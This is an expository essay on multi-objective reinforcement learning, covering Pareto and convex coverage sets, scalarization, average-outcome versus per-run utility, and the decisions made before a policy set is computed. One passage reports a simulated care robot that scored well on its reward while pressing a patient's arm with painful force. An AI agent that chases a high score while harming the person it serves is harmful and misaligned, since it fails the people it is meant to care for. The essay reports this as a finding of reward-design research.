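# Pareto coverage sets in multi-objective reinforcement learning: computing the options first and choosing among values later

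## What it means to postpone a trade-off between values

Multi-objective reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to pursue several goals at once, where doing better on one may mean doing worse on another. The operator of a hydroelectric dam, for example, wants to produce electricity but also to keep enough water for irrigation without flooding the towns along the shore. Most designers handle such conflicts by giving each goal a weight and training the agent to maximise the weighted total. They therefore settle the trade-off before anyone has seen how the agent behaves under those weights. The alternative is to compute a coverage set, a collection of behaviours that includes a best one for every weighing of the goals that people have not yet ruled out, and to let people choose from it afterwards. A Pareto coverage set is the version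 that assumes the least about how people weigh the goals. It assumes only that improving on one goal, with the others unchanged, never makes things worse.

It is less clear how much of the value judgement is actually postponed. Working that out requires a fairly exact account of what is missing before the choice and what the choice adds.

### Partial orderings and completions

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) uses the example of choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona. Barcelona has Gaudí's architecture, and Lisbon costs less. Suppose another agency offers the same week in Barcelona for 200 euros more. Anyone who cares about money and architecture will rank the cheaper Barcelona trip above the more expensive one. Lisbon can't yet be ranked against either Barcelona trip, because it is cheaper than both but worse on architecture. A ranking that orders some pairs and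 leaves others unranked is called a partial ordering.

A completion is a full ranking that keeps every comparison in the partial ordering and fills in the missing ones. Ignoring ties, the three trips have exactly three completions, with Lisbon first, in the middle or last. All of them rank the cheaper Barcelona trip above the more expensive one, so the traveller can rule out the more expensive trip as a first choice without considering personal taste. Choosing between the remaining two trips requires knowing how many euros an afternoon with Gaudí's architecture is worth to this traveller.

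### Reinforcement learning with a list of rewards

In ordinary reinforcement learning an agent acts step by step and receives a number, the reward, after each step. The standard model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a function T that gives the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function R, a probability distribution μ over starting states and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. A policy, written π, is a rule that tells the agent what to do in each situation. Its value is the total reward that the agent can expect from following it:

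V(π) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … | π ]

Here r₁ is the first reward, r₂ the second, and so on, and E is the average over all chance outcomes. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps after the first counts for about 35 percent of its face value. Since V(π) is a single number, any two policies can be compared, and either one has the higher value or they tie. By a classic theorem, some policy does at least as well as every other from every state, so the designer never has to accept a lower value from one starting state to get a higher value from another.

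Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, get from here to the multi-objective Markov decision process, or MOMDP, by changing one item. The reward function now returns a list of n numbers, one per objective. The formula for value looks the same, but each r in it is a list, and so is the result:

V(π) = (V₁(π), V₂(π), …, Vₙ(π))

A policy's value vector is its expected total reward on each objective. The survey's main example is a public transport system that should keep both travel times and pollution down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a city has three possible timetables. The fast one has the value vector (−2, −9), the clean one (−6, −3) and the old one (−7, −4). The first entry is the penalty for travel time and the second is the penalty for pollution. Both are written as negative numbers, so values nearer to zero are better.

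The clean timetable beats the old one on both counts. The general form of this relation is Pareto dominance. A policy π dominates another policy π′ when it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one:

Vᵢ(π) ≥ Vᵢ(π′) for every objective i, and Vᵢ(π) > Vᵢ(π′) for some i

Dominance is only a partial ordering. It removes the old timetable and gives no verdict on fast against clean, just as price and architecture gave none on Lisbon against Barcelona. For a verdict we need a scalarization, a function f that turns a value vector into one number with the help of a list of weights w. In symbols, the score of a policy is u(π) = f(V(π), w). The simplest scalarization is a weighted sum,

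u(π) = w₁V₁(π) + w₂V₂(π) + … + wₙVₙ(π)

with positive weights that add up to 1. Each weight fixes how much one unit of its objective contributes to the score. With equal weights the fast timetable scores −5.5 and the clean one −4.5, so clean wins. Put 0.7 on travel time and 0.3 on pollution, and fast wins with −4.1 against −5.1. The verdict flips at a weight of 0.6 on travel time, where the two tie. The old timetable stays exactly one point behind the clean one at every weight.

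If a scalarization rises whenever an objective improves, it completes the dominance ordering. It ranks an option above any option it dominates, and it also compares every pair that dominance leaves unranked. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, call the same function a utility function, and the two terms are interchangeable.

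### When the weights arrive

If someone can supply the weights at the start, there may be little reason to keep the list of rewards. Roijers and colleagues therefore sort problems by when, if ever, the weights become available.

In the unknown weights scenario, the weights exist but become known late. Economists can put a price on the hours that commuters lose, and the transport company pays for its pollution in credits that trade on an open market, so both objectives translate into money. But the price of credits changes constantly, and replanning a complicated network every day may be infeasible. The company can split the work into three phases. In the learning phase (a planning phase, if the company already has a model of the network), an algorithm computes a set of timetables that contains a best one for any price. In the selection phase, a computer scores each timetable at the current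 price and picks the one with the highest score. In the execution phase, the buses run on that timetable. Learning a whole set takes more computation than learning a single timetable, but the company does it once and in advance, when it has computing power to spare. The company postpones measuring the price of credits, and nobody has to deliberate about values when that price arrives.

The decision support scenario requires a value judgement because nobody can state the weights, either before or after learning. Economists may be unable to price the lost hours. A new train line may speed up everyone's journey but spoil a beautiful view, and a planner may not know how to put a number on the view. If a committee or a legislature decides, its members will also disagree with one another. The algorithm still learns as before, discarding every policy that no admissible weighting would put first.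 In the selection phase, however, the people in charge look at the surviving policies and what each would deliver, then pick one to execute without using a formula to choose it.

Roijers and colleagues accept that the view could in principle be given a number, for instance from the fall in house prices once the line blocks it. But they argue that setting weights forces people to judge hypothetical trade-offs, which can be much harder than choosing among actual alternatives. They add that decision analysts usually present the alternatives before asking for preferences for this reason. Their argument seems right, at least where people can take in all the alternatives, which gets harder as the set grows.

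Wang describes a study in which Bertsimas and colleagues used simulation, rather than reinforcement learning, to examine how far donated livers should travel. Sharing livers more widely gives the sickest patients access to more organs but increases transport time and damage in transit. The researchers simulated hundreds of allocation rules on historical US data and recorded each rule's total deaths, variation in access between regions, transport distances and spread of transplants across levels of severity. They plotted which rules were dominated by others and left policymakers to choose among the rest. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, suggest a similar arrangement for AI systems that serve people with different values, in which the stakeholders would choose a policy by consultation or vote. They warn that this takes time and is subject to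 the known limits of voting.

The known weights scenario has no selection phase. The city states its weights, the algorithm learns one policy and the agent executes it. If the scalarization is a weighted sum, the designer can apply it to the reward at each step, and the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. This can fail with other scalarizations. Suppose the law fines the city only once its pollution for the year passes a cap. The harm of a tonne emitted in December then depends on everything emitted since January, so the designer cannot score each step separately and add up the scores, as most standard algorithms require. Special multi-objective methods may still help here, even though the city made its value judgement before learning began.

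Hayes and colleagues later added three more scenarios, in which the agent asks about preferences while it learns, the preferences change over time, or the user reviews a choice and adjusts it before execution. All three use the same components as the earlier scenarios but introduce information about preferences at a different point.

### The case against tuning a single reward

Many designers face the second scenario but treat it as the third. They guess weights, train an agent, watch it, then change the weights and retrain until the behaviour looks acceptable. Hayes and colleagues give five reasons to distrust this routine.

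Their first objection is that the search stops at the first acceptable policy after trying only a few of the possible scalarizations, so it may miss a much better one. Their example is a wet clutch, a part of a transmission that should engage quickly and smoothly. An early study trained a controller on one combined reward and got acceptable results. A later study tried several utility functions with various settings and found better policies.

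There is a fair amount of evidence that designing rewards by trial and error is common and that people are not very good at it. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports on eight publications that describe how the reward for a self-driving car was designed, and in all eight the designers had adjusted a weighted sum by trial and error. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners, 92 percent of whom had designed their latest reward this way. They also asked 30 experts to write a reward for a small grid world in which the agent has to keep itself fed and can eat only when it is not thirsty. Of these experts, 53 percent wrote rewards whose best policy departed significantly from what they intended.

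Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, had 11 practitioners set the eight weights of a simulated lunar lander to match an expert's preferences among landings. Five of them could see how their weights scored pairs of recorded landings. They revised the weights 50 times on average, yet agents trained on the results touched down on the pad in only 20 percent of trials. The other six also received a running score for how well their weights agreed with the expert. They averaged 44 revisions, and their agents touched down on the pad in 63 percent of trials. With groups this small the percentages are rough, and their standard errors are close to 20 points each.

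These studies only partly support the complaint. The grid world had one goal and no conflict of values, and the mistakes there were in putting a simple task into numbers. A faulty reward for one objective will still be faulty in a multi-objective method.

Language models now often run the loop in place of engineers. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six published systems of this kind and finds that further rounds bring diminishing returns, probably because most of the generated rewards are weighted sums and later rounds mainly adjust the coefficients. High scores did not guarantee good behaviour. In a simulated care task, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. The automated search is faster, but it still tries a limited number of rewards and keeps the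 one that scores best.

*Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025), however, finds that simulated human arm movements are fairly robust to the choice of reward weights. When the reward included no penalty for effort, varying the weight on distance across three orders of magnitude made hardly any difference, although too heavy a penalty for effort caused the task to fail. A designer gains little from computing a whole set of policies when the weights affect behaviour this little.

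Hayes and colleagues' second reason concerns who decides. An engineer who sets the weights has to guess both the preferences of, say, the government that answers for the reservoir and how the weights will change behaviour. The effect on behaviour is hard to predict because doubling the weight on electricity does not generally double the electricity produced. In self-driving cars, according to Wang, the standard practice is for planning software to pick the path with the best weighted sum of safety, comfort, progress and other terms, with engineers setting the weights by running test scenarios. These weights distribute risk among people on the road, though nobody claims that they express a defensible judgement about who should bear it.

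Combining values into a single score also makes an agent's decisions harder to explain. Suppose a household robot has smashed a vase and its owner asks why it did not swerve. If the robot uses one combined value, it can report only that swerving would have lowered that value by 3.451. With a value vector, it could report that swerving would have removed nearly all risk to the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by half a percentage point. The owner could then tell whether the robot overestimated the danger to the dog or estimated it correctly but gave it too much weight.

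The fourth reason is that some preferences do not fit into a reward that adds up step by step. A concern for fair outcomes among several people is one case that Hayes and colleagues mention, and the pollution cap above is another. (Whether one reward number can in principle express every goal is a dispute of its own.)

Finally, people change their minds, and an agent trained on one set of weights then needs retraining. Alegre, Serifi and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *AMOR* for a robot that imitates recorded human motion. They trained a single policy that takes the weights of seven reward terms as an input, and they drew new random weights for every training episode. A user can therefore change the weights after training and see the movement change at once. They wanted this because they train in simulation, and a real robot usually needs far more weight on smoothness than a simulated one,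 so the right weights become clear only when the real robot moves. This is the unknown weights scenario again, with the hardware's behaviour as the unknown instead of the market price.

Only three of the five reasons support computing many policies and choosing among them later: designers search for weights without fully knowing what they will produce, engineers make decisions that should not be theirs, and changing the weights means retraining. The other two can be addressed without postponing the choice. The robot needs separate estimates for each objective to explain the broken vase, but a designer can keep those estimates while training one policy on fixed weights. Preferences that a weighted sum cannot represent call for a different scalarization, which the city could still choose on the first day.

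### The completion that still takes place

Roijers and colleagues base their approach on the explicit premise that, before execution, somebody selects one policy by reducing each policy's value vector to a single number. This scalarization may be implicit, "embedded in the thought-process of the user", but they hold that it still happens. An algorithm can therefore stop once it has found a set that contains a best policy for every scalarization still possible, since that set will contain a best policy for whichever one is used at selection.

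As a description of people, this is open to doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* discusses Joseph Raz's example of a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but to many people it does not seem better. Philosophers call such options incommensurable. No utility function can represent this relation, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes choosing an option that is at least as good as every other from choosing one that is not worse than any other, and somebody who follows the second rule can still pick a career without ranking the two. Some philosophers instead think that one career is better but we cannot tell which, and others think that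 words like "better" are vague.

A weaker form of the premise still holds. Roijers and colleagues report that, for some families of scalarizations, every undominated policy is optimal under some choice of weights. So whichever undominated policy the user picks, the agent will behave as though it had been trained on a scalarization that makes that policy optimal. The choice does not show that the user had this scalarization in mind or would apply it again next year. It may not even determine a full ranking. For example, a traveller who books the cheaper Barcelona trip has not revealed whether Lisbon comes second or third. Software that infers a person's utility function from a few choices, and then searches the set on that person's behalf, relies on the stronger claim that the person has a stable scalarization.

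The weaker claim is enough for the basic method. The method postpones a completion, or at least the part that determines which policy comes first, but it still needs one because the city can run only one of its timetables at a time.

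## Choosing which set of policies to compute

Hayes and colleagues recommend establishing what the designers already know about the utility function and which kinds of policy the users will accept before computing a set of policies. The right set depends on both, and for the same problem it may contain a handful of policies or several hundred.

### Coverage sets for a hospital robot

Suppose a hospital robot delivers medicines and linen at night. The hospital scores it on the number of deliveries and on quiet, from 0 to 10. The robot can run five policies, each of which gives the same result every night, and it cannot switch policies before morning. The numbers in this example are invented.

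| Policy | Deliveries | Quiet |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 7 | 6 |
| D | 4 | 7 |
| E | 3 | 5 |

C and D both dominate E. Nothing dominates the other four, so A, B, C and D form the Pareto front.

The general definitions start from a family of scalarizations. Write Π for all the policies that people allow, and f(V(π), w) for the score of policy π under weights w. Roijers and colleagues define the undominated set as every policy that some choice of weights puts first, if only in a tie:

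U(Π) = { π in Π : for some w, f(V(π), w) ≥ f(V(π′), w) for every π′ in Π }

This set can contain more than anyone needs. If engineers wrote two programs that both score (7, 6), both could belong to it, and the hospital would lose nothing by deleting one. A coverage set is any part of U(Π) that still contains a best policy for every w:

CS(Π) ⊆ U(Π), and for every w some π in CS(Π) has f(V(π), w) ≥ f(V(π′), w) for every π′ in Π

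A problem has one undominated set for a given family but may have many coverage sets, and the smallest is usually the most useful.

If the family consists of weighted sums, the undominated set is called the convex hull, and a coverage set is called a convex coverage set (CCS). If we know only that the score never falls when an objective improves, we need a Pareto coverage set (PCS). This is a subset of the Pareto front that contains, for every policy in Π, a policy that either dominates it or has the same value vector. In practice, we keep one policy for each value vector on the front.

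The robot's PCS contains policies A, B, C and D, while its CCS contains only A, B and C. With weight w on deliveries and 1 − w on quiet, A scores 10w, B scores 10 − 10w, C scores 6 + w and D scores 7 − 3w. B scores highest when w is below 4/11, C when w is between 4/11 and 2/3, and A when w is above 2/3. D never has the highest score. It comes closest at w = 4/11, where it scores 5.91 and B and C tie at 6.36.

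D does win under other scalarizations. The Tchebycheff function measures how far a policy falls short of an ideal point on each objective, multiplies each shortfall by its weight, and takes the largest result as the penalty. A tiny extra term makes the score improve with every improvement in an objective. With an ideal point of (10, 10) and weights of 1/3 on deliveries and 2/3 on quiet, D's shortfalls of 6 and 3 both become 2 after weighting, so its penalty is 2. The penalty is 2.67 for C, 3.33 for B and 6.67 for A, so D comes first. Every policy on a Pareto front is best under this function for some weights, so a designer who knows only that utility increases with each objective has no grounds for deleting any.

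Many researchers define the solution as the Pareto front. Roijers and colleagues call this the axiomatic approach and prefer to derive the solution set from what we know about the users. Both approaches lead to the Pareto front when we know only that utility increases with each objective. With more information, the second approach can give a smaller set because, as *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, it considers only policies that maximise the user's utility.

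### When a Pareto coverage set is necessary

Roijers and colleagues sort problems by whether users need one policy or several, whether utility is a weighted sum of the objectives or just some increasing function of them, and whether a policy may act at random. In the previous section's scenarios, the algorithm has to return several policies if the weights are known late or never. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same circumstances, and a stationary one chooses actions based only on the current state, not on the time or earlier events. When several policies are needed, the set to compute depends on the other two distinctions as follows.

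| | Deterministic policies only | Random policies allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Utility is a weighted sum | CCS of deterministic stationary policies | the same CCS |
| Utility is merely increasing | PCS of deterministic policies, including non-stationary ones | CCS of deterministic stationary policies, which the users can mix |

The top row holds because any fixed weights turn the problem into ordinary reinforcement learning, where some deterministic stationary policy is always optimal, so policies that randomize or use memory can't do better.

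The bottom right entry is more surprising, and it depends on mixture policies. A mixture policy draws one policy at the start, with fixed probabilities, and follows it throughout. Its value vector is the average of the ingredients' vectors, weighted by those probabilities. If the robot runs C with probability 4/7 and B otherwise, it gets

(4/7)(7, 6) + (3/7)(0, 10) = (4, 7.71)

which dominates D's (4, 7). The same works for any policy that is on the Pareto front but missing from the CCS. Join neighbouring members of the CCS with straight lines, and mixtures can reach every point on those lines. No policy can lie beyond them, because it would then win under some weighted sum, and the CCS already contains a deterministic policy that does at least as well under that sum. The ingredients do have to be neighbours. Mixing A and B equally gives (5, 5), which C dominates.

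So if the hospital accepts random draws, it can store three policies and build any point of the continuous Pareto front from them. Roijers and colleagues conclude that a PCS is necessary only when users need several policies, utility may be nonlinear and policies must be deterministic. In every other multi-policy case, a CCS is enough. They had not seen this stated before, although the Pareto front is the most common solution concept in the field.

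Later work shows that there are milder ways to randomise than drawing a policy at the start. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that stationary policies, which randomise as they go, can reach every attainable value vector. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that a policy between two neighbouring corners of the front has to randomise in at most one state, so the robot might behave predictably everywhere except at one junction. Usage of the term PCS has also shifted. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) allows random policies but still seeks a PCS, meaning a policy for every point on the continuous front. By the older argument, the policies at the corners would be enough if users are willing to mix them.

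Users may have good reasons to refuse random policies. Patients would probably object if a computer picked their medicine by lot, and Hayes and colleagues rule out any dam policy that has some chance of flooding the town below, however good its other outcomes. However, *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that for concave welfare functions, which reward balance between objectives, some random policy is at least as fair as the best deterministic one. This result concerns fairness in average outcomes. By that measure, a robot treats two wards equally if it tosses a coin each evening to decide which one to serve, even though the other ward gets no service that night.

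Designers who know more about utility can shrink the set further. They can allow a slack ε and drop a policy if another comes within ε of it, or does better, on every objective. With a slack of 1, C makes D redundant. They can also assume that, for a fixed total, a smaller gap between objectives is always better. They then sort each value vector from worst to best and compare the running totals. A and B both become (0, 10), D becomes (4, 11) and C becomes (6, 13), so C dominates all the others. Roijers and colleagues warn that this assumption is strong. In the robot example, it leaves only C and requires the hospital to treat one delivery as equal to one point of quiet.

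### Policies that change with time

The table asks for non-stationary policies when utility is nonlinear and policies are deterministic. An example from D. J. White's work of 1982, which Roijers and colleagues adapt, explains why. There is a single state, and at every step the agent chooses among three actions worth (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). A deterministic stationary policy has to repeat one action forever. The resulting values, with discount factor γ, are

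always the first: (3/(1 − γ), 0)
always the second: (0, 3/(1 − γ))
always the third: (1/(1 − γ), 1/(1 − γ))

None of these dominates another. Now let the agent alternate between the first two actions, starting with the first. It collects 3 on the first objective at steps one, three, five and so on, and 3 on the second objective at the steps between:

alternating: (3/(1 − γ²), 3γ/(1 − γ²))

The first entry of alternation's value always exceeds 1/(1 − γ), and the second does when 3γ > 1 + γ, or γ > 0.5. With γ = 0.9, alternation has a value of about (15.8, 14.2), while the third action has only (10, 10). An algorithm that searched only stationary policies would return the third action as a compromise and miss alternation, which is much better on both objectives.

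The threshold of 0.5 applies only to strict alternation. Taking the first action once and the second from then on is worth (3, 3γ/(1 − γ)), which dominates the third action for any γ from 1/3 to 2/3. Some deterministic schedule dominates the third action unless γ is below 1/3, where the agent discounts the future so heavily that later rewards cannot make up for what it gives up at the first step.

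A fair draw between the first two actions would also beat the third, averaging (15, 15) at γ = 0.9. But each draw gives either (30, 0) or (0, 30), whereas alternating between the actions gives some of each every time. If the hospital let its robot switch policies during the night, and deliveries and quiet built up evenly, following C for 4/7 of the night and B for the rest would give about (4, 7.71) every night. Policy D would then be redundant even without randomness, so it stays on the front only because the robot has to keep one policy until morning.

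### The average outcome and the single run

All the sets so far compare expected totals. Whether that is appropriate depends on when people apply their utility function. Let G be the list of totals from one run, such as one night. The two standard criteria are

utility of the average outcome: u(E[G])
average utility of each run: E[u(G)]

The literature calls the first scalarised expected returns (SER) and the second expected scalarised returns (ESR). The two agree when utility is a weighted sum. *AETDICE* (2026) notes that expectation and scalarisation no longer commute when utility is nonlinear, and different policies can then be optimal under each criterion.

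Suppose the hospital needs four deliveries and a quiet score of 7, and is only as satisfied as the need that the robot meets less well:

u = min(deliveries/4, quiet/7)

D scores exactly 1. The mixture of B and C also scores 1 on its average outcome of (4, 7.71), and a slightly different mixture, with C at probability 8/13, reaches 1.08. The hospital can therefore safely delete D if it only scores average outcomes. But no single night has the average outcome. On C nights the hospital gets plenty of deliveries and a quiet score of 6, worth 0.86. On B nights no medicine arrives, which is worth 0. The first mixture therefore averages 4/7 × 0.86, or about 0.49, while D scores 1 every night. The best single policy left in the CCS is C, with 0.86.

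Whoever computed the CCS and discarded D made a value judgement. They assumed either that the hospital weighs deliveries against quiet at a constant rate, or that it cares about its average over many nights and will let good nights make up for bad ones. The hospital may well accept that trade-off for linen but not for medicines. Under average utility per run, drawing a policy at random never helps, because the draw's utility is the average of its policies' utilities, and at least one of those policies does as well on its own. So the conclusion that a CCS suffices once people allow random policies holds for nonlinear utility only when they care about the average outcome.

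The disagreement can arise without any extreme outcomes. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2021) compares two lotteries under the utility x₁² + x₂². The first gives (4, 3) or (2, 3) with equal chances. The second gives (1, 3) with probability 0.9 and (10, 2) with probability 0.1. Their average outcomes are (3, 3) and (1.9, 2.9), with utilities of 18 and 12.02, so the first lottery ranks higher. But when utility is calculated for each run and then averaged, the results are 19 and 19.4, and the second ranks higher because this user values the rare 10 so highly.

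Choosing a criterion also requires deciding what counts as a run. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) describes one commuter who has a monthly travel budget and needs to be on time at least three days in four, and another who can never be late. It uses the average outcome for the first and utility per run for the second, counting each journey as a run. If a run were a month, however, utility per run would also apply to the first commuter, because a cheap month doesn't make up for an earlier one over budget.

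Outcomes can matter over several timescales at once. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) models three employees who share three tasks involving toxic substances over a 30-day month. A worker's daily dose is the task's toxicity times one minus the worker's skill, plus some noise. In the model, harm rises fastest around a dose of 25 units for a day and 400 for a month. The most skilled worker takes in about 17.5 units a day on the most toxic task, which is below the daily level but adds up to 525 over the month. If the second most skilled worker takes over for a day, that worker takes in about 28 units, which is too much for one day. The paper reports that optimising for the day, the month or the long-run average leads to different policies, and that considering all three together leads to different ones again. It argues that the field has not yet optimised for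 several timescales simultaneously.

Memory, too, is more useful when utility is applied to each run's total rather than to the average over runs. In an example from Roijers and colleagues, utility is the smaller of two totals. An agent reaches a state having already collected either (5, 0) or (3, 3), and can now add (4, 4) or (0, 5). It should add (0, 5) in the first case and (4, 4) in the second, to finish with (5, 5) or (7, 7). If the two histories are equally likely, its average utility is 6 per run, while an agent without memory gets at best 5.5, by always adding (4, 4). If utility is instead applied to the average total, the agent without memory can choose by tossing a fair coin and reach an average of (6, 6), the same as the agent with memory. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026) relies on a general theorem that, with randomness allowed, remembering the past adds no Pareto-optimal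 value vector.

### Larger sets for single runs

Keeping the whole Pareto front would have kept D, but even the Pareto front can exclude the best option. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Röpke, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) describes a patient who wants a treatment that is both effective and comfortable, with utility equal to the product of the two. One treatment gives (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal chances, and the other always gives (0.45, 0.45). The first has the better average, (0.5, 0.5), so it dominates the second and the Pareto front excludes the second. But the patient will probably go through treatment only once, and the first treatment always leaves them with nothing on one of the two objectives. Its average utility is therefore 0, compared with 0.2025 for the second.

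To avoid such losses, an algorithm has to compare whole distributions of outcomes. For any list of totals v, let F(v) be the probability that a run's totals are at most v on every objective. One policy distributionally dominates another if its F is no higher at any v and if, for at least one objective taken alone, the same probability is strictly lower for some total. The distributional undominated set contains every policy that no other policy distributionally dominates. It includes the Pareto front, because distributional dominance implies Pareto dominance. The convex distributional undominated set also leaves out any policy that a mixture of the others distributionally dominates. Both sets include the convex hull, but the convex version need not include the whole Pareto front. For the robot, both sets consist of A, B, C and D. The mixture of B and C has a 3/7 chance of no deliveries, so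 it does not dominate D.

Röpke and colleagues computed these sets for randomly generated problems with two objectives, five at each size.

| Size of problem | Distributional undominated set | Share in its convex version | Share on the Pareto front | Share on the convex hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 states, 2 actions, 3 steps | 13 policies | 96% | 40% | 36% |
| 10 states, 3 actions, 5 steps | 372 policies | 61% | 6% | 3% |
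| 15 states, 4 actions, 7 steps | 639 policies | 53% | 3% | 1% |

In the largest problems, this comes to roughly 20 policies on the Pareto front and more than 300 in the convex version of the distributional set. The exact counts are only a rough guide, because the algorithm merged similar distributions to keep its intermediate sets small, and random problems lack the structure of real ones. Still, the difference matters even in problems this tiny, since a committee could read through 20 policies but would struggle with 300.

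Even the largest of these sets does not suit everyone. Röpke and colleagues prove, for two objectives, that it suits people who are risk-averse in the sense that an extra unit of one objective is worth no more to them when they have more of the other (∂²u/∂x₁∂x₂ ≤ 0). The patient in their example is not risk-averse in this sense, because comfort is worth more to that patient the better the treatment works. The set keeps the right treatment in that example, but it can leave out the best treatment for such a patient. Suppose one treatment gives (1.01, 0) or (0, 1) with equal chances, and another gives (1, 1) or (0, 0) with equal chances. The first dominates the second by the definition above, so the algorithm deletes the second. But a patient whose utility is the product of the two objectives gets an average utility of 0 from the first and 0.5 from the second. A hospital whose utility is the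 smaller of two scores could lose an option in the same way.

### Undominated, or best under some completion

Economists had already studied choice with a partial ordering. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, rebuilt the standard theory of choice under risk without assuming that people can compare every pair of options. Evren (2012) explains in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* that this early work sought one utility function that agrees with a person's ranking wherever the person can compare two options. Any option that maximises that function is undominated. (In a 1964 correction, Aumann withdrew one theorem as originally stated but showed that it holds when finitely many linear functions define the ranking, as they do for Pareto dominance.) But a single function completes the ranking in only one possible way, so it identifies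 one option that the person might reasonably choose and gives no information about the others.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, therefore represent a partial ordering by a whole set 𝒰 of utility functions. Under the usual axioms apart from completeness, a lottery p is at least as good as q exactly when every function in the set agrees:

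p ≿ q if and only if E[u(p)] ≥ E[u(q)] for every u in 𝒰

*Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) offers a natural reading of the ranking as the unanimous judgment of a group whose members each have complete preferences. Pareto dominance fits this form, with one member for each objective.

If any full ranking counts as a completion, an option is undominated exactly when some completion puts it first, at least with finitely many options. For example, we can put D at the top and arrange the other policies below it in any order that respects dominance. The equivalence fails when completions have to take a particular form, such as a weighted sum. D beats C only when the weight on deliveries is below 1/4, and beats B only when that weight is above 3/7, so no weighting puts D ahead of both.

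Writers on imprecise probability disagree about this distinction. The statistician Peter Walley would keep every option that is maximal, meaning that no other option is better under all the probabilities a person considers possible. The philosopher Isaac Levi would keep only the E-admissible options, those that are best under at least one of these probabilities. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) explains that Walley's rule allows a different probability to support an option against each alternative, while Levi's requires one probability that supports it against all of them. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) observes that Levi's rule selects directly from the whole set of options, without producing a ranking of pairs.

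Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, gives an example that closely matches the robot example. A coin lands heads with a probability somewhere between 28 and 70 percent. The second bet pays 0 on heads and 4 on tails, the third pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and the fifth pays 2.35 either way. The fifth bet beats the third if the probability of heads is below 0.35, and beats the second if it is above about 0.41. The fifth bet is therefore maximal but not E-admissible. If the bettor takes the second bet with probability 0.2 and the third with probability 0.8, the expected payoff is 2.4 whichever way the coin falls, so this random draw beats the fifth bet just as the mixture of B and C beat D. Troffaes shows that the two rules select the same options once people may randomise, and counts it in favour of Levi's rule that no random draw can beat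 an option it selects.

Evren proves a similar result for partial preferences over lotteries. If the available lotteries form a convex set, as they do when people may choose at random between any two of them, an option is undominated exactly when it is best under some utility function in a suitable set. If that set includes functions that give an objective zero weight, a dominated option may count as best. For example, if a robot is judged only on deliveries, (10, 0) and (10, −1) score the same. But if we exclude those functions, some end points of a smoothly curved front may not be best under any remaining function. This problem doesn't arise in a finite MOMDP, because its front has flat faces and corners, and according to *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* every Pareto-optimal corner is best for some strictly positive weights.

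The argument against the fifth bet applies to D only if deliveries and quiet can also be averaged over a draw. The bets' payoffs can be averaged because they are already in units of utility, so a bettor who accepts expected utility has to agree that 2.4 is better than 2.35. Deliveries and quiet are not in units of utility. A hospital that needs its medicines every night can therefore accept expected utility, apply it to the utility of each night, and still prefer D to the draw.

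## What has been settled before the set exists

Before computing a set of policies for the hospital robot, someone has to decide what to count (here, deliveries and quiet), how to score it, how much next year matters compared with tonight, which utility functions the hospital might have, and what to do when two policies score the same. The algorithm needs these decisions to run, so they can't wait until the selection phase. Each decision can remove a policy that the people choosing later would have wanted.

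### Counting and measuring the objectives

Policy E makes three deliveries and scores 5 for quiet, so C and D both dominate it. But suppose E also keeps the robot well away from patients who walk the corridors at night, which nobody listed as an objective. If it were listed, E might score 9 on it and no other policy more than 6, so nothing would dominate E and it would belong on the front. Because it isn't listed, the algorithm deletes E, and no weighting of deliveries against quiet can bring it back.

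Adding an objective can remove a policy from the Pareto front only if another policy previously had the same value vector, because any policy that dominates it on the longer list must be at least as good on the shorter one. Each addition tends to enlarge the set, and with enough objectives almost every policy survives, so the people choosing have to compare nearly all of them. Instead of listing every possible objective, a designer can check for missing ones with less effort by showing these people a few of the policies that the algorithm is about to delete and asking whether anyone has a reason to keep one. If the reason has nothing to do with deliveries or quiet, an objective is probably missing.

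More systematic checks exist for single rewards. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* sets out eight, many of which apply to any utility function over whole runs. It applies them to 19 publications about self-driving cars and finds several recurring faults. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive framework for validating rewards, but notes that people have to do these checks by hand. It considers one of them, whether the reward accidentally encourages undesired behaviour, impractical to verify manually in a domain as complex as driving.

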